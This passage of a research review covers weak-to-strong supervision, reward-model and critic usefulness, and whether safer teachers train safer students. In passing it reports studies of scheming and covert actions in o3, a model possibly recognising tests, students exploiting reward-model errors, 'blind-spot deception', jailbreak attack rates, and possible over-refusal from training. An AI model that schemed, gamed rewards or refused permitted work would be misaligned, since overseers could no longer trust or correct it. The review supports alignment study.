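Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students, although they had more capacity to learn them. This may not hold when people supervise. Future models will have read vast amounts of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 predicted a small model's.

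### When disagreement is improvement

A student that agrees with its teacher on everything can't be better than the teacher, so any improvement must involve disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees:

$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}$$

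The errors are average squared distances from the correct answers. The *misfit* is the average squared distance between the trained student's answers and the teacher's labels.

Suppose a request and a paraphrase of it both deserve a harmfulness score of 4, but an inconsistent teacher scores them 5 and 1. The student represents the two wordings the same way, so it has to give them the same score. The single score closest to the teacher's labels is 3.

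| | Request | Paraphrase | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 4 | 4 | |
| Teacher | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Student | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The student differs from the teacher by two points on each wording, so the misfit is 4, which equals the drop in error from 5 to 1.

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem if each pair of scores is plotted as a point on a graph. The student can only reach points on the diagonal line where the two scores are equal, and the correct answer, (4, 4), is on that line. Training moves the student to the point on the line nearest the teacher. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so the teacher, the student and the correct answer form a right-angled triangle. The teacher's squared error therefore equals the misfit plus the student's squared error.

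The answers a student can reach may form a region instead of a line. If the region is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle but never narrower. If the angle were narrower, a small step towards the correct answer would also bring the student closer to the teacher, so the student could not be at the point nearest the teacher. A wider angle makes the student's improvement larger than the misfit, which is why the improvement in the theorem is "at least" the misfit.

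The proof assumes that the task is to predict a number, that training finds the best fit to the teacher, and that the answers the student can reach form a convex set that includes the correct one. The set is convex if training changes only the student's last layer. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version, with added error terms, for limited data and a student that can only come close to the correct answer.

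The assumption about the correct answer matters most for alignment. Suppose the paraphrase changes the meaning of the request, so that the correct scores are 5 and 1. The teacher is then perfect, but the student still learns 3 and 3, and the same misfit of 4 measures how much worse the student is than its teacher. A developer who sees a student disagree with its supervisor can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the student is better or worse than the supervisor.

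In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) point out that much of the theory, including this theorem, assumes that the student's internal representations stay fixed. They analysed simple models, including one whose representations change. In that model, the student learned the easy, task-specific part of a problem from the teacher and kept its knowledge of the hard part from pretraining. They also found that a student can smooth out noise that the teacher overfitted, unless the teacher had already smoothed its own predictions enough. How far a student can surpass its teacher therefore depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes as well as the number.

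### Teachers that make different mistakes

Misfit is known only after training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a measure that could predict the student's gain beforehand, and chose the similarity of the two models' mistakes. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

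$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions if their mistakes are unrelated. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses each model's probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

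Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1–3B parameters with three students of 7–9B on 15 of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues. Students gained more when their mistakes were less similar to the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student. With those differences held constant, it was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

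These teachers were weaker only in general ability. After fine-tuning on the task, they averaged 79.2%, while the students averaged 75.1% before training. After learning from these teachers, the students averaged 82.5%, a PGR of 0.46 when computed from the averages.

A weaker teacher could improve a student by *eliciting* knowledge the student already has or by providing *complementary* knowledge it lacks. To separate these effects, Goel and colleagues trained a copy of each student on correct labels and treated the questions it got right as what the student already knew. Where this copy was right and the teacher was wrong, the weakly taught student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. Where the teacher was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to complementary knowledge. The second figure is probably too high,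 because two training runs of the same model get somewhat different questions right even without a teacher. Still, it suggests that the usual ceiling is too low, since a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with the teacher's.

This seems to conflict with on-policy distillation, where teachers close to the student often worked best. But a teacher that only labels examples doesn't have to judge the student's writing, so it can help if the teacher makes different mistakes from the student. That advantage may shrink as AI improves. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them.

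### A small labeller against GPT-4

The experiments above tested whether a student could choose the right answer, while Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested the replies that students wrote. They used conversations in which people had compared pairs of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on some of these human labels and had it label the rest. They then trained students of up to 13 billion parameters on its labels, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

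A separate, large reward model scored the students' replies. Students trained on the small model's labels did about as well as, or slightly better than, students trained on human labels. For a student with 1.3 billion parameters, labellers with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave nearly equal results, and OPT-125M gave better results than GPT-4. However, OPT-125M had been trained on thousands of human labels from the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. A labeller's training on the standard it applies can therefore matter more than its general capability.

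OPT-125M's labels agreed with people's on only 60.6% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Tao and Li trained some students on the labels that matched people's and others on the labels that contradicted them.

| Labels used | Average score of the student's replies |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 4.84 |
| Only labels that matched people's | 4.78 |
| Only labels that contradicted people's | 4.01 |

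Even the labels that contradicted human preferences improved the student. One reason is that most of them compared replies of similar quality. The reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher on 44.3% of these pairs, and the average difference between chosen and rejected replies was small. The difference was much larger on pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed.

The training procedure probably explains some of the gain too. Before using DPO, Tao and Li fine-tuned each student on the chosen replies, which would teach an untrained model to hold a conversation whichever replies the labeller chose. The results are also hard to interpret as evidence about safety, because the score combines helpfulness with harmlessness. A student could score higher by becoming more helpful even if it became less safe.

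### Learning from a difference

OPT-125M labelled replies written by people and other models, but weak models can also write the replies themselves. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a small model wrote the "chosen" answers and an even smaller one wrote the "rejected" answers. The student was an 8B model from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. The standard recipe takes answers from models as large as 72B and uses GPT-4o to choose between them. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, mostly of capability.

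| Chosen answers over rejected answers | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the standard recipe, and even a model that scored more than 11 points below the student helped to improve the student. One of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is closer to aligned behaviour because it tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. On that test, answers from Qwen 1.5B, which scores 46.5, raised the student's score from 46.8 to 52.1.

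Training a stronger model to copy weaker models' answers can make it worse. In one experiment, fine-tuning an 8B Llama model on weaker models' chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference tuning on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5. Fine-tuning moves the student towards the quality of the answers it copies, whereas preference tuning teaches it the difference between the better and worse answers. If both answers contain the same mistake, comparing them gives the student no reason to adopt it.

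Geng and colleagues showed this by counting the bold headings in a model's answers. A 3B Llama model wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1. Training it to prefer two over three reduced the average to 1.1. From the pairs that favoured three headings, the model learned that more were better but not where to stop. Training a student to prefer the slightly more cautious of two replies might likewise make it refuse far too often, though the study did not test this.

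They also proved that the method can work in a simplified model, where each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's direction and the correct one, so that α is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_{\text{better}}-\alpha_{\text{worse}})\,(1-\alpha_{\text{student}}^2)\;>\;\alpha_{\text{student}}\,s$$

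Here *s* measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. If the student has an α of 0.8 and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.3, both teachers are worse than the student, but moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one still adds 0.2 in the correct direction. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves as long as *s* is below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so *s* is usually close to zero.

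Goel and colleagues found that real models' errors are often related. Suppose the better teacher is more accurate than the worse one but also flatters users more. If the student already tends to flatter, *s* is positive, and training on these pairs could strengthen the habit.

Students improved as the average quality difference between paired answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, with little further gain beyond that. But pairing answers from a 72B Qwen model with those from a 32B or 14B model made the student worse, possibly because training reduced the probability of both answers when both were better than the student's own. The student had already learned from people's and GPT-4o's answers, so the weak pairs replaced strong teachers only in preference tuning.

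### Deciding which weak labels to trust

On a task similar to the 2023 reward-modelling one, later methods have recovered far more of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5B Qwen model to teach a 4B Qwen model to identify the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then reached 0.97 in five days.

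Several of the agents' methods use the student's own knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, asks the untrained student for its preference, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability for A becomes

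$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}=0.61$$

and the new label still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.21 and the new label favours B. The student trains on these combined labels, and the method then repeats the estimate with the trained student's predictions.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked for checking mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well for checking code, with a PGR of 0.47. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-combining method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the score improved by only 0.5 points, within the noise, because the student's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so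 some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the method to the test.

*Trust Functions* (2026) takes the evidence from the teacher instead. A small network uses the teacher's internal activations to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, and the student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct. Each student then teaches a larger one, and the gains build up along the chain. Burns and colleagues had found that a simpler chain helped with chess but not with reward modelling.

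A student can have high average accuracy and still fail where the teacher has the least knowledge. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studied these failures, which it calls "blind-spot deception". The best warning sign was high variance in the stronger model, calculated from its confidence. A developer would therefore need to test the student separately on cases where the teacher had low confidence. None of these methods has been shown to make a student's own replies more honest or improve its refusals.

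### When the judge falls too far behind

All these methods need the weak teacher's labels to contain some useful information. *Debate* is one way to get better verdicts from a weak judge. Two stronger models argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with many combinations of models, using three rounds of argument on questions from TruthfulQA.

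They measured general ability in Elo points, a rating system from chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of contests between them, which is 91% for a gap of 400. More capable models were better judges but hardly any better at winning debates. This is encouraging because it suggests a judge doesn't automatically become easier to fool as the debaters improve. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, general ability made little difference to how well models judged or debated.

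Engels and colleagues still estimated a success rate of only 51.7% at a gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for a judge that guessed. Their estimate allows for oversight in several steps, with each trusted model judging a slightly stronger one, and assumes that the trends they measured continue.

They did not train a student on the verdicts, but the formula for noisy rewards suggests what would happen. If a judge's verdicts were right 51.7% of the time and its errors were random, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers would be 1 − 0.483 − 0.483 = 0.034, about 3% of the difference a perfect judge would give. Even a slight systematic bias in the judge could outweigh a signal that small.

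## What makes a judge or critic useful to the model it corrects?

A student model learns very little from a judge whose verdicts are barely better than chance. It can learn almost as little from a judge that ranks every pair of answers correctly, because reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Similarly, a critic can give good advice that the student is unable to act on. Most of the experiments below used general chat, writing, mathematics or web pages. Only the last two concern aligned behaviour, and they tested how well judges grade rather than how well they teach.

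### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that this leaves out something training needs. Suppose a student has only two answers to a question. It writes the better one, A, with probability *p* and the worse one, B, with probability 1 − *p*. Its average score is

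$$J=p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B$$

A language model computes *p* from an adjustable number θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>), so *p* changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) as θ changes. The gradient, which sets how strongly training pushes the student towards A, is therefore

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)$$

| Student's probability of writing A | Score for A | Score for B | Gradient | Reward variance |
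|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.16 |

A judge that scores the better answer, A, at 0.9 and the worse one at 0.1 pushes the student 40 times as hard as a judge that scores them 0.51 and 0.49, although both rank the answers correctly. But scores of 0.9 and 0.1 hardly change a student that writes A only 1% of the time. If a judge ranks the answers backwards, a wide gap between its scores pushes the student just as hard towards the worse answer.

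The last column shows the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between a score and the mean score, over the answers this student tends to write. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise a language model's average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

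The comparison makes sense only if the judges use the same scale, since multiplying every score by 40 would fix the second row. A judge is more useful when it uses more of that scale to separate the student's typical answers. A judge that uses most of the scale to tell gibberish from fluent text may give two fluent answers nearly the same score. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, partly corrects for this by dividing score differences by the standard deviation of scores within a group of answers to the same question. But it can't separate tied scores, and it magnifies small errors along with small differences.

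### Six reward models for one student

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of human preferences so that they knew the correct ranking of any two answers. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public collection, and made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

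| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's answers | Accuracy on the public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% student answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the student much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the student's improvement, measured by ArmoRM, had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the student's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the public ones. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

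The negative correlations depend heavily on the artificial sixth model. Reward variance and accuracy on the student's answers rank the other five models in exactly the same order, so the results for those five can't show which property made a better teacher. The experiment gives stronger evidence against testing a reward model on text the student didn't write, because models that were accurate on the public answers but not on the student's own tended to teach badly.

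In the first couple of passes, training on one of the less accurate reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM's original scores, although ArmoRM was also used to measure success. This advantage is temporary because, with longer training, the student stops improving sooner under an imperfect reward model and may get worse as it learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

### The best reward model depends on the student

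Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama students with four publicly available reward models. The reward model that improved a student most varied between students and was not always the most accurate. Reward variance indicates how fast a student will learn from a judge, whether or not the judge is accurate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every student, and its scores rose the most, but it was inaccurate, so the students' answers did not improve to match.

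Accuracy matters more when a judge only picks the best of several finished answers and no training follows. Only the ranking counts then, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice. But a judge that picks answers well may still work badly in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model that were about equally good at picking answers from a 1B Llama model. When the Llama model trained on their scores, it soon got worse with two of the three because it learned to exploit their errors.

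A judge that reasons before giving a score may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), students trained by judges that did not reason earned ever higher scores from those judges, while their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge began to fall. Students trained by reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold-standard judge. But that judge is also a model, and two models can share a weakness, so its high scores don't prove that the answers were good.

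### When a wrong score helps

Some of a judge's errors affect the student more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the push on each answer equals its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the student's average score. The table applies this formula to an invented student that usually writes poor answers, often mediocre ones and almost never excellent ones.

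| Answer | Probability | Correct score | Push | Score from a judge that underrates the mediocre answer | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | +0.014 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | +0.372 | −1 | −0.006 |
| Poor | 0.69 | −1 | −0.386 | −1 | −0.014 |

Correct scores push the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly as the excellent one, because the student writes the mediocre answer more often. Shang and colleagues proved that a student can then stay stuck on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. A judge that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as poor avoids this, because only the excellent answer then gains probability. Errors usually do little harm if they affect answers the student almost never writes, or if the wrong score is still below the student's average.

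The same effect can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen model to follow two formatting rules in the same answer. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half marks for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. A judge that gives blanket refusals partial credit for being safe, even though they are unhelpful, might similarly teach a student only to refuse, though the study did not test this.

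To see whether these ideas help in choosing a reward model, Shang and colleagues trained each of four students with 13 different reward models. Their adjusted measure of accuracy ignores errors in which every wrongly favoured answer still scores below the student's average. It usually predicted the student's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Training a student remains a much better test of a reward model than any of these accuracy scores.

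### Judges that work through a list of criteria

A developer can also change how a judge reports its verdicts. In the medical and scientific experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each question had its own list of criteria, and a student's reward was the weighted share of those criteria that its answer met. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 made their larger judge, a 20B model, less accurate in all four settings. Yet the scores produced fewer ties and led to the better student in seven of eight comparisons. The differences were at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, but they again show that a less accurate judge can be more useful.

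Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it produced the best student in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its explanation first, a mistake there can carry over into the verdict. Assessing all the criteria in one call took less compute but produced the better student in only six of 16 comparisons. It also made a 3B judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part of the list.

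### Finding faults and helping to fix them

A critic needs to be able to tell good answers from bad ones (*discriminability*) and give advice that leads to a better answer (*helpfulness*). Suppose a student gets 60 of 100 problems right. A critic that finds fault with every answer might help the student fix 15 of the 40 wrong answers but also lead it to spoil 12 of the 60 right ones, leaving 63 right. If the critic gave the same advice only on the wrong answers, the student would end up with 75 right.

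Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that training a critic only to be helpful doesn't reliably teach it to recognise both right and wrong answers. When they rewarded a mathematics critic for whether the student's second attempt was right, the critic became too cautious. It stopped leading the student to spoil right answers, but left too many wrong ones unchanged. When they gave the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic became too aggressive and led the student to spoil more right answers. In each case, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other.

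They therefore trained the critic in two stages:

1. The critic earns a reward of 1 for correctly stating whether the student's first attempt is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. It earns 1 if the student's second attempt is right, plus 0.2 times the reward from stage 1. A KL penalty keeps it close to the critic that stage 1 produced.

The table shows results for a 3B Qwen student on MATH, a set of competition problems.

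| Critic | Accuracy of the critic's verdicts | Student's accuracy after revising |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Stage 1 only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Stage 2 only | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Most of the benefit remained without stage 1, probably because stage 2 also rewards correct verdicts. A poor critic can be worse than no critic. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the fine-tuned critic lowered the student's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it to 56.7%. The student's parameters stayed fixed, so these results show how well a critic corrects answers but don't show whether a student can learn to do without one.

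Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, did change the student, training a single 9B Qwen model to write, criticise and revise web pages. To measure discriminability, they added the critic's accuracy on requirements the page met to its accuracy on those it failed, then subtracted 1. A critic that approves everything therefore scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. They measured helpfulness as the average improvement in browser tests after revision. The table gives the scores of revised pages on two benchmarks.

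| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Discriminability only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Discriminability, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

The staged reward worked best on both benchmarks, though by only one point on WebRise. The model's first drafts, written without criticism, also improved, scoring 39.1 on WebRise and 34.2 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 35.6 and 22.6 for a model trained to write and revise without critiques. Learning to criticise web pages therefore seems to have made the model better at writing them.

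### A critic trained for its student

Critiques that look good don't necessarily lead to good revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded critics according to the share of a student's revisions that a judge preferred to the original answer, counting ties as half. It tested the critics on conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code.

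| Critic | Revisions preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| None (the student revises alone) | 72.6% |
| Untrained 7B Llama | 70.8% |
| Untrained 70B Llama | 72.4% |
| 7B Llama trained on which critiques looked better | 72.3% |
| 7B Llama trained on the revisions that followed | 81.1% |

The untrained critics helped the student no more than revising alone did. Training critics on which of two critiques looked better hardly helped, but training on the results of the student's revisions made the 7B critic more useful than an untrained model ten times larger. Like the tutors rewarded for a student's progress, a critic trained this way depends on an accurate measure of improvement.

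Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, examined why better-looking critiques may not help. They kept the student and its first draft fixed and replaced an 8B critic with a 32B or 70B one. On a ten-point scale, a judge rated the larger critics' critiques 0.10 to 0.33 points higher, but the revisions were only 0.02 to 0.15 points better. Giving the same critique to a larger student improved the revisions more, by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

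In one example, an 8B Qwen student had to revise a martial-arts story. An 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the student made most of the changes. A 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the dialogue. The judge rated the 32B critique higher (9.0 versus 8.3), but rated the student lower on how closely it followed the advice (3.5 versus 8.75).

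Kim and colleagues then trained an 8B critic on a score that measures whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the student acts on it and whether that aspect of the text improves. They used DPO to train the student, making the texts it revised after critique more likely than its first drafts. They tested the student, an 8B Qwen model, on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

| Source of the critiques | Student's score after training |
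|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 72.33 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 |
| 8B critic trained for a 3B Llama student | 74.62 |
| 8B critic trained for a 4B Qwen student | 75.08 |
| 8B critic trained for this student | 75.96 |
| 8B critic and student trained in turn | 76.72 |

The small critic beat the large one by only 0.55 points, but when people compared the two students' writing on 50 prompts, they preferred the small critic's student in 35 cases and the large critic's in seven. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the large critic, a 120B model, had no training as a critic and provided the scores used to train the small one.

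The critics trained for other students give cleaner evidence that matching the critic to the student matters. All three 8B critics started from the same model and had the same amount of training, but only the one trained for this student beat the 120B critic. Specific advice also mattered. Before any student training, a second attempt raised the score by 0.97 points with no critique, by 0.55 with a critique written for a different text, and by 2.78 with the matched critic's critique of the text being revised.

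Training the critic and student in turn added another 0.76 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the critic adapting to the student, whose weaknesses and ability to follow advice change as it learns. But this student also trained in three rounds, each on its own newer drafts, while the students of fixed critics trained in one. Training a student in three rounds with a fixed critic would show how much of the gain came from updating the critic.

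### Judges that apply written principles

The standard for aligned behaviour is often written down. *Reflect* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade replies against two constitutions, one with twelve principles and one with ten. The grades measured whether a reply followed each principle, not whether people liked it. Fifty people also graded replies the same way, and their judgements were reasonably consistent with GPT-4.1's, although applying such principles is partly subjective.

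A judge may still respond to how a principle is worded as well as to what it means. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. They used four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked each rewrite. Because judges sometimes change their verdicts when nothing has changed, the study subtracts that background rate:

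$$\text{excess flips}=P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite})-P(\text{verdict changes on a repeat})$$

The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect for three of the four judges. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the judges did apply the content of the policy. These figures suggest that real changes in policy had a much larger effect than the rewrites, although Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in strength.

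More worryingly, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts came from clear-cut cases in which the policy's meaning had stayed the same. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on a repeat, but 31% of its changes also came from such cases.

Weng and colleagues did not train a student on these verdicts. Switching between equivalent wordings during training might make it harder for a student to exploit errors that depend on wording, much as shuffling the order of answers makes position bias harder to exploit. This would need to be tested by training a student.

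## Do safer teachers produce safer students?

A developer who wants a student to refuse harmful requests might pick a teacher that refuses them reliably. Several recent experiments test this choice by training the same student with different teachers and counting its harmful answers. They are the most direct evidence on how to choose a teacher of aligned behaviour, although most cover only refusals. Many use *deliberative alignment*, in which a model learns to reason about a safety policy before it answers.

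### Teaching a policy and then removing it

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Developers delete the policy, leaving the request, the reasoning and the answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy scores these examples, and developers discard the poor ones.
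4. The student trains to produce the reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to learn what the policy says.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model scoring the student's answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

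The method also works beyond refusals. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, training o3 on a policy against scheming cut its rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, though rare serious failures remained. Some of the drop may have come from o3 getting better at recognising tests. In the original method, the teacher and student were the same model, so OpenAI's results don't show whether a different teacher would have done better.

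### Seven teachers and six students

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang used the same pipeline with separate teachers and students. Six of the seven teachers were DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, built on Qwen and Llama models of 1.5B to 70B parameters, and the other was Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The students were ordinary chat models of 0.5B to 14B parameters. They filtered the training data with Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, which labels answers as safe or unsafe.

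The same model also judged the students. A student's *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that it answered unsafely. The 3,718 test prompts came from three collections and included many *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. The table shows the average rate over the three collections, measured before reinforcement learning, for four of the students and for all six together.

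| Teacher | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | All six students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 21.5% | 31.7% | 35.0% | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.3% | 19.3% | 17.3% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.2% | 20.8% | 23.0% | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.4% | 12.8% | 22.5% | 9.1% | 19.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20.4% | 36.6% | 21.7% | 13.6% | 21.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 22.1% | 26.3% | 30.6% | 18.8% | 23.1% |
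| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 18.1% | 43.2% | 27.4% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.5% | 22.5% | 37.3% | 47.9% | 41.1% |

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts but didn't reliably produce safer students. The 70B teacher was the best of the seven for the 1.5B Qwen student and the worst for the Llama student, which became twice as unsafe as it was before training.

QwQ-32B's students were far less safe than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's. The two teachers have the same number of parameters and come from the same base model, so size can't explain the difference. Of the five QwQ students with a known starting score, four became less safe. One possible reason is that QwQ tends to reason at length. The researchers cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so a student that learned to do the same might not have reached its refusal.

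Filtering may explain why a teacher's own safety mattered so little. Once Llama Guard has removed the unsafe answers, students train only on answers that passed, whichever teacher wrote them. A less safe teacher loses more examples to the filter, but its remaining answers differ from a safer teacher's mainly in style and quality of reasoning.

### What a weak teacher costs

The smallest teacher produced the safest students on average, but those students lost much of their general ability. Pathmanathan and Huang report that the 14B student's general utility fell by 48–57% with the 1.5B teacher. It scored 44.2% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 27.4% on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. With the 32B R1 teacher, the same student scored 87.1% and 75.3%, and its attack success rate was only 1.3 percentage points higher.

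This loss also makes the safety scores harder to interpret. A student that can no longer do school mathematics may also be unable to write usable instructions for a crime, and the judge may label its confused attempt as safe.

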